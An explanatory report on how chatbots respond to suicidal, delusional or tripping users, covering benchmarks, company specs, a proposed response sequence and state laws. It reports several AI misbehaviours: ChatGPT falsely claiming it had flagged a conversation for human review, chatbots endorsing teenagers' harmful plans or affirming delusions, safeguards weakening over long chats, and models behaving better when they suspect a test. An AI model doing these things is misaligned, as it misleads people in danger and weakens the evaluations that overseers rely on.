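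## How do chatbots perform in tests of crisis and delusion conversations?

Tests can give some idea of how often chatbots reply as ChatGPT did to one man, and whether newer models do better, which his transcript alone can't show. Researchers send chatbots single questions, play patients themselves, have another AI model play the patient, or read real users' conversations. Current models usually respond well when someone says outright that they are suicidal, but the results are worse and harder to interpret when the danger emerges gradually.

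### Single questions

In the simplest tests, a researcher sends one message and grades the reply. In 2025, McBain and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 30 questions about suicide that experts had sorted by risk. They asked each model every question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, GPT-4o mini and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three models declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. Across the four studies that the review compared, chatbots performed acceptably when risk was very low or very high, but badly at the levels in between. In one of those studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every military veteran it assessed, regardless of how acute the risk was.

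McBain's team counted direct answers without rating the quality of the responses, so a kind refusal with a helpline number scored the same as a curt one.

A second study by McBain's team had chatbots rate other people's replies to suicidal patients in 24 hypothetical scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were closer to the experts' than those of trained mental health professionals, according to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*. GPT-4o performed about as well as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did, which is worrying because chatbots have to choose their own replies.

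Tests in this field have usually asked chatbots single questions, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. These tests are easy to repeat, which matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. But they can't show how a chatbot responds when the user pushes back, or when the worrying details are spread over an hour of conversation.

### A researcher posing as a teenager

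For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) played three troubled teenagers in conversations of 15 to 30 minutes with ten chatbots, which included general-purpose chatbots, therapy apps and companions. Each teenager asked each chatbot to support two bad ideas, and Clark pressed for a clear answer. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, according to the paper, though its tables add up to 20.

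All ten chatbots opposed a manic boy's plan to try cocaine. But four supported his plan to leave school because God had told him to start a street mission, and nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month without talking to any human. Three went along with her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without understanding that she meant suicide. ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one idea each, while the companion app Nomi endorsed five.

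These chatbots recognised danger when the teenager named it but often missed it when the teenager presented it as a personal or spiritual choice. People who are manic or tripping often talk in the second way. The 32% is not a general failure rate, because Clark picked the chatbots, played every teenager and scored the answers alone, and the models are now old.

### AI models as patients

Most of the larger tests from 2026 use one language model to play the patient and another to grade the chatbot. This lets researchers run thousands of long conversations without putting anyone at risk, but how realistic the patient is depends on the model playing it.

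Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations about suicide with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The simulated users ranged from no risk to immediate risk, and some were much more open about their risk than others. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part.

Bentley and colleagues found that the chatbots almost never overlooked a warning sign. Clinicians saw a high potential for harm for that reason in only 4 of 270 ratings. But in 144 ratings (53%), they saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, which 988 counsellors must always ask about.

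*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a much larger test. It ran 33 models through 200 simulated cases of up to 20 turns, involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, drug or alcohol misuse, or no risk. Varying each model's instructions and reasoning settings produced 125 versions. On a 100-point scale, the average score was 99.8 for clinical judgement, which covers recognising and interpreting risk. The average was 79.9 for exploring the risk, such as finding out how immediate it was and what might protect the person, and the lowest score was 22.1.

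The best models did very well. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score for risk, 96.1, and GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 99.0. GPT-5.2 did best on suicide and GPT-5.5 on substance misuse. On average, scores were less than half a point lower in imminent-risk cases than in low-risk cases.

Vowels and colleagues also tried instructing each model to be a warm source of emotional support that listens before making suggestions. Compared with an instruction to be "a helpful assistant", the warm prompt raised the risk score in 24 of 61 comparisons and lowered it in 37. The gain was large for one weak model, but the average change was close to zero. Giving models more time to reason didn't help on average either. So someone who writes a gentle trip-sitter persona can't assume it makes the underlying model safer.

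K-Bench's simulated patients used language similar to that of real people in 50 conversations with a mental health chatbot. But the real conversations came from studies that didn't let people at risk continue, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated crises were realistic.

### Psychosis and mania

Suicide has received most of the attention. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, also tested psychosis and mania, which are closer to the states a user might be in during or after a trip. They combined five conditions with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan, to create 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to draw out an unsafe reply within ten turns. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10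 (clearly harmful).

Across 810 conversations, nine chatbots scored worst for psychosis and mania and best for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also did badly when the user wanted to glorify an extreme state, as someone might by calling a sleepless week an awakening. Simulated users with no mental health problem got safer replies to the same kinds of request.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the best possible score. GPT-5 came second at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

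A Claude model had played the user and graded the replies, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. They say this rules out favouritism, but they compared the 1.9 with scores the Claude judge had given the other chatbots. GPT-5.2, as a second judge, rated the conversations much as Claude Opus 4.5 had, which is more reassuring. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, whose Copilot was not among the nine chatbots.

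On 31 August 2026, the research group Transluce published the largest independent test so far. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. To make the simulated users more realistic, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Transluce found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as stories and role-play about suicide.

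### OpenAI's own results

In October 2025, OpenAI reported how an update had changed GPT-5's answers in more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. An automated grader measured how often they complied with the company's rules:

| Type of conversation | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
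| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 27% is not GPT-5's usual success rate with psychotic users. The improvement is still very large. But OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model to follow them and then graded it against them, so the result shows that the training worked but doesn't show whether the rules were right.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the updated model with GPT-4o on the same difficult material. The updated model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about severe symptoms and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, but it did not eliminate them in either category.

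Later versions didn't improve steadily, and two models with nearly the same name can behave very differently with a psychotic user. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the safety report published with the model, includes a test covering delusions, psychosis and mania. GPT-5.1 Instant avoided prohibited replies 88.3% of the time, while GPT-5.1 Thinking did so 68.4% of the time. The two GPT-5.2 versions scored 99.5% and 91.5%.

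OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes harder tests in which no single message reveals that the user may harm themselves or someone else, so the model has to piece together signs from the whole conversation. OpenAI reports significant gains on these tests. It also tested the model with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, which could help if a user mentions poor sleep one day and a divine mission a few days later.

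### Anthropic's own results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, most clearly shows the difference between one message and a whole conversation. For the whole-conversation test, experts wrote instructions for a simulated user, and a conversation passed only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran the tests in its claude.ai app and through the API, which other companies use to build products on the model.

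| Model | Single risky messages, API | Whole conversations, API | Whole conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |

All these figures concern suicide and self-harm. The margins of error on the long tests are as high as 14 points, so the table cannot be used to rank the models.

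Some drop is inevitable, because a long conversation gives the model more chances to fail. But if Fable 5.1 got 99.3% of replies right and its errors were independent, it would pass about 87% of 20-reply conversations. The drop to 60% suggests that the long conversations contain harder situations, that the model gets worse as they go on, or both.

Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the instructions that claude.ai adds to each conversation. The API tests used no such instructions, and a company that builds a trip-sitting app through the API has to write its own. The 60% API result may therefore be a better guide to some purpose-built chatbots than the 94% claude.ai result, although Anthropic ran both tests without some of the other safeguards it applies in real use.

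Scores also depend on who defines a good answer. In Anthropic's grading of single harmful requests of all kinds, Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Opus 5 through the API, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case it refused to give a dose but explained how to inject more safely. The grader marked this as a failure, but a harm-reduction worker might have marked it as a success. Anthropic says that the grading is deliberately strict and that many of these replies about drugs discouraged their use.

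### What real conversations add

*Beyond Simulations* avoided the problem of artificial patients by reviewing 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. It also gave Ash standard test questions, including McBain's. Ash failed on suicide and self-harm far more often in the tests than in real use. Clinicians checked the conversations that an automated judge had flagged and found no suicidal user who hadn't received crisis resources, but three mentions of self-harm had not triggered a crisis response.

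This is a good result for Ash, and a reminder that deliberately difficult tests overstate how often chatbots fail in everyday use. But the clinicians looked only at flagged conversations, so any crisis the judge missed would have counted as safe. The standard, giving someone a helpline number, was also modest.

OpenAI also used real conversations to check its October 2025 update, and estimated that replies breaking its rules on severe symptoms had become 65% less frequent. It didn't publish the rate before or after. The estimate would fit a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and with so many users, the higher rates would mean many more replies that break the rules.

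### How often clinicians disagree

All these scores depend on someone's judgment of what makes a good reply. OpenAI drew its graders from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them helped with the update by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. When two of its experts judged whether the same reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

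Agreement of 71% between OpenAI's experts is less impressive than it sounds, because two people will sometimes agree by chance. If each approved half of the replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, only three percentage points below 71%. OpenAI didn't say what share of replies its experts approved.

Raters also disagreed in the other studies. Weilnhammer's team had 27 clinicians rate how concerning individual replies were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Vowels and colleagues used six clinicians, including some trainees, who first practised on five transcripts and discussed their ratings. They agreed 89.4% of the time on the main items, but only 65.7% of the time on the severity of suicide risk. Many of the disagreements were about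 whether a risk was high or imminent, the distinction crisis lines use to decide whether to send an ambulance.

Both teams report that their automated judge agreed with clinicians more often than the clinicians agreed with each other. In K-Bench, the judge's agreement rate was 94.2%, but its developers had tuned it to match the clinicians' agreed answers. Those are easier to match than one person's opinion because individual quirks average out. The judge is probably consistent enough to compare models, but its ratings can't establish which reply was right when experienced clinicians disagree.

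### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' replies to simulated users became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly when the users were manic or psychotic. The simulated users were trying to provoke a failure and may have pushed harder with each turn, so the chatbots may not have been getting worse on their own.

The team therefore ran a second experiment on 482 conversations. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were about 0.4 points safer on the 10-point scale than those in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the difference lasted at least five turns. The effect is small, but it is decent evidence that one bad reply makes the next more likely. It fits Mehta's finding that a chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest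 influence on its later ones.

Anthropic's reviewers noticed something similar in Fable 5.1, which sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set when handling several types of harmful request. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, which suggests training can reduce the problem.

Even the long conversations in these tests were much shorter than some real ones. Those in Weilnhammer's study stopped at ten turns and those in K-Bench at 20, while Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT about his supposed mathematical discovery for more than 300 hours. Both studies also used the API, so they couldn't test the effect of an app's memory.

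### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave better when a conversation looks like a test. Simulated patients can be too articulate or reveal their symptoms in too convenient an order. If the model is more careful with them than with real people, its score will be too high.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results. OpenAI looked for "metagaming", in which the model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade or monitor it. The alignment tests were mostly about whether the model stays within its authority, not about crisis conversations. They also can't detect a suspicion of being tested that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

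Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was being tested, and clinicians rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine. But a model may detect patterns that a clinician misses, and the nine chatbots tested were older than Astra. The best check is to compare test results with real conversations, though usually only the chatbot's company can do this.

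Chatbots' test scores look better when they recognize that they are being tested, but choosing unusually difficult cases has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out, so comparisons between models on the same test are more trustworthy than any claim about how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### A test for someone who is tripping

None of these tests describes a user who is on a psychedelic during the conversation. K-Bench comes closest, with cases of substance misuse and users whose thinking is "substantially impaired", but its developers keep the cases secret and don't say whether any of those users is intoxicated at the time. A chatbot's high score on suicide or mania cases is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it would respond to someone on a psychedelic.

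A proper test could use pairs of simulated users who begin with the same words. Both might write that they feel strange and can't think, but one is having an ordinary trip while the other is dangerously hot and has stopped sweating. Each would reveal these details only if the chatbot asked. Graders would count missed emergencies and unnecessary ambulance calls separately, because a chatbot could avoid missing any emergency by sending everyone to hospital.

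The messages would also need realistic timing. A simulated user might write nonsense, repeat a question or go silent for 40 minutes, and the test would record whether the product did anything in response. Other simulated users could be highly suggestible and adopt whatever meaning the chatbot offered, which would show how much the chatbot was adding to their beliefs. Some should return three days later, cheerful and barely sleeping. Having simulated sober users ask the same questions would show whether the chatbot responds differently to someone who has taken a drug.

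Emergency physicians could grade the medical decisions, and experienced sitters could grade the rest. The graders would sometimes disagree about when reassurance is enough, and the results should include how often they disagree.

The test would need to include emergencies far more often than they occur in real life. Fireside Project's volunteers escalated roughly one conversation in 300, so at that rate a test would need about 15,000 conversations to include 50 emergencies. Even if a chatbot caught all 50, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

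Simulated trips may be poor imitations of real ones, because language models were probably trained on far fewer messages typed at the height of a trip than polished trip reports. Fireside's text conversations could provide better examples if callers agreed to their use. A later study could let volunteers in a supervised drug trial exchange a few messages with a chatbot while their monitors stayed in the room.

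## How should a model respond to someone who is tripping or in crisis?

Evaluators have to decide what a good reply is before they can grade a chatbot's replies to someone who is tripping. OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidance on how their models should respond to users who are suicidal or delusional. A frightened person on mushrooms can sound suicidal or delusional, but the right reply is often different because the drug will wear off in a few hours and may harm them physically in the meantime.

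### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026, built around five values: models should stay true to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. OpenAI also wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, which may well happen in a conversation with someone at the height of a trip.

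According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. These are good aims, but they are too general to determine what a model should write to a person who thinks the walls are breathing.

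The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has more specific guidance. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the latest changes and found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. So the 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide, though OpenAI may have changed individual examples. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't help a model learn to handle difficult cases.

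OpenAI (2025) made its ban on encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania a root rule, which neither users nor companies building on the model can override. On paper, the ban applies even when the model is playing a shaman. The model should acknowledge what the user feels without endorsing or adding to a groundless belief that could distress them.

In one example, a user thinks that newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user seems calm, the model can gently ask about times when the newscasters didn't match what they were thinking. If the belief is upsetting them, OpenAI considers that reply inadequate and wants the model to suggest talking to a clinician or a trusted person. In another example, a user feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The model should mention the lack of sleep and encourage rest, and not search for cheap flights.

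The 2025 rules could place conflicting demands on a model when a user asks about drugs. It must refuse to help with illegal activity once the user reveals that intention, but OpenAI also promises ChatGPT's users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". The conflict mostly disappears when someone has already eaten mushrooms, because helping them stay safe doesn't help them break the law.

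None of the sample conversations in the 2025 rules on self-harm, mania and imminent danger involves an intoxicated user. The most useful rule for such a user is probably that models should try to prevent imminent physical harm. This rule also covers live video. The model should stay quiet until there is a clear sign of danger, such as a pan starting to smoke while the user is out of view, and then speak up. A chatbot with access to a camera could in principle watch over a tripping user in the same way, although a failing heart is much harder to recognise than a burning pan.

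In the passages of the 2026 revision that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also says a model may point out overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but should not replace the user's decision with its own guess about what they "really" want. This works well for a sober adult but is harder to apply to someone whose judgement will be very different in six hours.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, but says that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. It applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

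*Anthropic Updates Claude’s Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness* reports that Claude should direct people to emergency services or basic safety guidance when a life is at risk. The constitution also discourages needless refusals and preachy or paternalistic replies. This guidance suggests that Claude should tell a tripping user with chest pain to call an ambulance, without lecturing them about drugs.

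In its description of how it protects users' wellbeing, Anthropic says Claude should respond to suicidal thoughts with compassion and point the user towards a helpline, a professional, or trusted friends or family. Its crisis banner draws on a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The description covers suicide, self-harm and delusions, but doesn't mention drugs or intoxication.

### A proposed sequence

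The following sequence is a proposal. It adapts what trip sitters, session monitors and crisis-line workers do, and nobody has tested it on people who are tripping.

1. Notice signs of an altered state. The user may mention a drug or several sleepless nights, or their writing may change sharply within an hour. None of these is proof, so the model should ask about it and not announce a diagnosis.
2. Ask what they took, when, and whether anyone is with them. It should ask one question at a time, because a person who is tripping may not manage four. If they sound hopeless, it should also ask directly about suicide, as 988 counsellors do.
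3. Check for medical danger. "How does your body feel?" is a better start than a list of symptoms, which could frighten a suggestible person into noticing all of them. If the answer is vague, the model should then ask about breathing, chest pain, fainting and overheating. Any sign of an emergency means calling an ambulance before doing anything else on this list.
4. Ground the person in short, plain sentences. The model can remind them that they took a drug and that its effects wear off, and suggest sitting down somewhere quiet. It should not tell them that they are physically fine, because it can't know that.
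5. Neither confirm nor attack unusual beliefs. "That sounds terrifying" is true whether or not the user has really met a demon.
6. Discourage more drugs and large decisions. Driving, resigning and confessing to an ex can all wait until the user has slept.
7. Bring in a person. This could be a sober friend who can come over, a psychedelic helpline, a crisis line or an ambulance, depending on the danger. The model can draft the text message to the friend.
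8. Stay until that person has taken over. The model should keep replying and ask whether the friend has arrived or the dispatcher has answered.

The order can vary. Someone who is panicking may need a calming sentence before they can answer questions. But the check for medical danger should come before any discussion of what the trip means, because that discussion can easily last an hour.

A human sitter can stay with someone for 20 minutes without saying a word. Most chatbots have to reply to every message, so the closest they can get to this kind of non-directive support is a short reply that doesn't ask a question or introduce a new idea.

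The last two steps work only if the model is honest about what it can do. False claims about this can be convincing. ChatGPT falsely promised to report Allan Brooks's conversation to OpenAI, and when he asked about the report a few hours later, it replied that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was marked for human review (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*).

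The same kind of invention could be deadly in a medical emergency, because someone who believes an ambulance is coming won't call one. OpenAI covers this in its 2025 rules, which list "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as an example of a bad reply to a user with a prowler outside. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them truthfully. For a tripping user, the model should say early on that it can't see or hear them and can't call anyone.

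### One conversation under three policies

In this invented example, a woman eats mushrooms alone at home. Ninety minutes later, she tells a chatbot that the walls are breathing, that she has broken her mind for good, and that God may be punishing her. Twenty minutes after that, she writes that her chest hurts and that she nearly fainted when she stood up.

Suppose first that the chatbot's policy is to refuse and give a hotline number. It answers her first message with, "I can't help with illegal drug use. If you are in crisis, please call 988." This doesn't encourage her or feed her fear about God, and it could lead her to a trained person. When she reports the chest pain, the chatbot tells her to call 911, which is right.

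She may never send the second message. She was frightened and alone, and the chatbot began by mentioning the law. It didn't ask whether anyone could come over or how her body felt. OpenAI would probably object to this reply too. In one of its 2025 examples, a suicidal user gets little more than a helpline number and a suggestion to find a therapist, and OpenAI marks that reply as a violation.

Now suppose the policy is to affirm and interpret. The chatbot writes, "You haven't broken anything. You're being shown something sacred. What does God want you to let go of?" The reply is warm, and she will probably keep talking. It also treats a difficult experience as potentially worthwhile, as the Zendo Project teaches its volunteers to do.

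A Zendo volunteer would let her find the meaning herself, but the chatbot has told a suggestible person that her vision is a divine message and, without checking, that nothing is broken. When her chest starts to hurt, it would most naturally continue with something like, "Your heart is opening. Breathe into it." That reply treats a possible emergency as part of the revelation, and she may lie there instead of getting help.

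In the proposed sequence, the chatbot grounds her, checks on her and then puts her in touch with a person. Its first reply might be, "That sounds really frightening. You took mushrooms, and they can make walls seem to move and fears feel completely true. Is anyone there with you?" When she says no, it asks how her body feels and whether she took anything else. Then it offers to help her write to a friend who could come over.

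When she reports the chest pain, the model writes, "Call 911 now and put the phone on speaker. Say that you took mushrooms, your chest hurts and you nearly fainted. Stay sitting or lying down." It tells her that the dispatcher matters more than the chat, so she shouldn't stop to type. If she says she can't make the call, it asks whether a neighbour could make it for her.

Panic can cause chest pain and faintness, but so can a heart problem, and neither she nor the chatbot can tell which this is. The sequence will therefore sometimes send an ambulance for a panic attack. She may get a large bill, and two strangers in uniform may arrive at the worst moment of her trip. These harms seem worth risking for chest pain with near-fainting, but not for "I feel strange".

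She may also refuse to call because she is afraid of the police. Many American states have laws that protect people from some drug charges if they seek help for an overdose. A chatbot can mention these laws but shouldn't promise that they will cover her. It should keep giving the medical reason for calling, and it still depends on her to make the call.

### Would a good chatbot encourage people to trip alone?

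If a chatbot handles that conversation well, people may hear about it and decide they don't need a human sitter. If enough people switch, the harm could outweigh the good the chatbot does.

To illustrate with invented rates, suppose serious harm happens to 10 in every 1,000 people who trip alone, 8 in 1,000 who trip alone with a good chatbot, and 4 in 1,000 who have a sober sitter. For every 1,000 people who would have been alone anyway, the chatbot prevents two cases of serious harm. For every 1,000 who give up a sitter for the chatbot, it adds four. The overall benefit therefore disappears once one person gives up a sitter for every two who would have been alone anyway.

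In one of the surveys of psychedelic users described earlier, 63.2% had a sitter for at least part of their trip. If everyone without a sitter used the chatbot, total harm would rise if more than about 29% of the people with sitters gave them up. People who take the drug only because the chatbot makes it feel safe would add even more harm per person, and 250 of them would cancel the benefit to 1,000 people who trip alone. Nobody has measured any of these rates, so the objection could be decisive or trivial.

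The argument is a good reason not to advertise a chatbot as a trip sitter, but not much reason to refuse to help the woman in the example. She has already taken the mushrooms, and a cold reply won't get her a sitter. A model can reasonably behave differently before and during a trip. If someone asks it a few days ahead to sit for them, it should say that it can't do a sitter's job, help them find someone who can, and suggest waiting if nobody is free.

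### When a referral feels like rejection

Some people Siddals and colleagues interviewed felt rejected by chatbots' safety messages, and someone who is tripping alone may feel even more rejected. If every reply ends with a hotline number, the user may conclude that the chatbot wants to be rid of them.

Fireside Project's volunteers rarely escalate a conversation and usually just talk to the caller. A model should clearly suggest that the user contact a person, explain why, and then keep talking. It should repeat the suggestion if something changes, such as a new symptom or a friend who doesn't answer.

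In 2025, OpenAI told its models never to change the subject or quit the conversation when a user discusses their mental health, though other companies can override this default, unlike the root rules. Some other safeguards could work against this instruction. For example, OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest taking a break after extended use. That is good advice for someone becoming manic at four in the morning, but a person alone at the peak of a trip could take it as being told to go away. The model should hold back that suggestion until somebody else is with them.

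Tests may be part of the problem, because a developer who trains a model mainly to pass emergency tests could easily end up with one that refers everybody to outside help. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents realistic conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, notes that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies.

In late 2025, Anthropic had its models take over real conversations midway from older versions of Claude. This is difficult because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. When the conversations involved mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

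Opus 4.5 did much worse in conversations where the older model may have been sycophantic, changing course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users can find excessive. The test used a broad set of conversations rather than only bad ones, so some may not have needed correcting, and the 10% figure probably makes Opus 4.5 look worse than it was. Even so, the results suggest that a warm model can have difficulty withdrawing an interpretation it has already given, so it is safer not to tell a tripping user that they are a prophet in the first place.

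### Respect for spiritual experiences

Many people take psychedelics for religious reasons, and some describe meeting God as one of the most important events of their lives. A chatbot that treats every such account as a symptom would insult these people and take a side on whether they really met God, which is not a question it should try to settle.

When a user describes a religious belief, it seems better to look at what the belief is leading them to do than at whether it is grounded. People disagree about whether belief in God is grounded, so OpenAI's rule against endorsing "ungrounded" beliefs isn't much help here. If a user says "I felt that God loves me," the model doesn't need to correct them and can ask what that was like. Whatever the user's religion, the model needs to address the physical danger immediately if they say "God wants me on the roof."

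Distress is a useful warning sign, but a model can't rely on it alone because a manic person may feel wonderful. In the newscaster example, the model should do more when the user is upset. The Iceland example handles this better because its warning signs are two sleepless nights and a sudden expensive plan, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the user is really approaching universal truths.

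A model that neither confirms nor denies a user's belief may still seem evasive. If a user on mushrooms asks directly whether God is punishing them, the model can say that it doesn't know how to answer, that mushrooms often make frightening thoughts feel certain, and that they can return to the question tomorrow. The user can then discuss it with a priest or a therapist, depending on their beliefs.

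### A model can't be sure who is intoxicated

Typed words are poor evidence of intoxication. A person who writes that the walls are breathing may be tripping, feverish, writing a novel, or testing the chatbot. A model that treats all of these people as impaired will annoy many who are not.

The early steps in the sequence do little harm if the model has guessed wrong. A sober user can answer "Have you taken anything tonight?" in one word. The answer helps the model identify which dangers to look for. The model should explain this to the user, and it should keep helping if the answer is yes. In 2025, OpenAI barred its models from asking about a user's intentions just to decide whether to refuse, but this question has a different purpose.

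The more drastic steps mostly don't depend on knowing whether the user is intoxicated. Someone with chest pain who nearly fainted should call an ambulance whether or not they have taken a drug. The uncertainty matters more when the user is making a decision. If a sober adult wants to leave their job, the model can raise concerns and then help with the resignation letter. If the same person is tripping, the model should try to delay the letter until morning. When it can't tell whether the person is sober, offering to save a draft is a sensible compromise.

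Memory complicates judging a user's present state. According to Newsroom America, the revised Spec has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what users want. A note that someone took mushrooms in June could help the model recognise a trip in July, but it could also lead the model to treat everything they write in August as a possible sign of drug use. The model should therefore ask about their present state rather than infer it from an old note.

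### When sober and tripping wishes conflict

A user might write in the afternoon, "If I want to take more tonight, talk me out of it," and then at ten that night, "Forget what I said. I feel amazing and I'm having the rest."

Under the 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction normally overrides an earlier one from the same person. Read literally, this rule lets a user who is tripping cancel a plan they made while sober. A purpose-built chatbot could prevent this by saving the plan in the app's own instructions, which outrank the user's messages. In a general-purpose chatbot, the plan is just another user message.

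A reasonable rule would be that during a trip, users can make the plan more cautious but not less. The same rule makes sense for consent to touch in psychedelic therapy. It seems compatible with OpenAI's warning about paternalism, which concerns a model that acts on its own guess about what someone wants. Here, the user told the model what they wanted when they could think clearly.

The model shouldn't always follow the plan a user made while sober, though. Someone may have named their sister as the person to call and then become terrified of her during the trip. The model should then suggest another person, unless the user's life is in danger and nobody else can help. A user may also have written beforehand, "Whatever happens, don't tell me to call an ambulance." The model should ignore that if they develop chest pain, because they almost certainly weren't imagining a heart attack when they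 wrote it.

A chatbot can only argue for the plan. If the user takes more mushrooms anyway, it should stop arguing, ask what they took and when, and go back to checking how they are.

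## What rules should govern how these chatbots are offered to the public?

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own rules for how their models respond to people in crisis, and can change them whenever they like. A law can impose duties that a company isn't free to drop. By December 2026, several American states had passed laws on chatbots and suicide, but hardly any of their provisions mention drugs, and none seems to have been written with a tripping user in mind.

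### Laws on companion chatbots

California's main law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators may not offer one, even to adults, without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

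The yearly count of referrals will be hard to interpret. It won't show whether anyone called the helpline or how many suicidal users never saw a referral, and a company could double it just by making its detector more sensitive.

New York's law took effect two months earlier. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the law covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Users can't sue under it, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

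The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares California's law with the laws Oregon and Washington passed in 2026. The main differences are below, along with New York's law and SB 1119, a newer California law for children.

| Law | In force | Crisis protocol | Telling users it's an AI | Extra rules for minors | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicide and self-harm | If a reasonable person could be misled | Break reminder every three hours | Yearly, to the state, from July 2027 |
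| New York | November 2025 | Suicide and self-harm | At the start and every three hours | None | None |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | The same, plus "additional intervention" if distress continues | If a reasonable person could be misled | Break reminders, no simulated emotional dependence | Yearly, to the public |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Also covers eating disorders | At the start and every three hours | Hourly reminders, no excessive praise | Publishes its protocol only |
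| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Alert a parent or connect the child to a crisis line | Repeated in long chats | Limits on time, memory and content | Independent audits |

A trip-sitting app with a memory and a kind persona would probably count as a companion chatbot in California. ChatGPT might too, because the laws in California and Washington classify chatbots by what they can do, regardless of what their makers intended, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In New York, an app could perhaps avoid the law by never asking an unprompted question about feelings. This gives its maker a small incentive to build a more passive chatbot, which would be a bad trip sitter if it never checked on the user.

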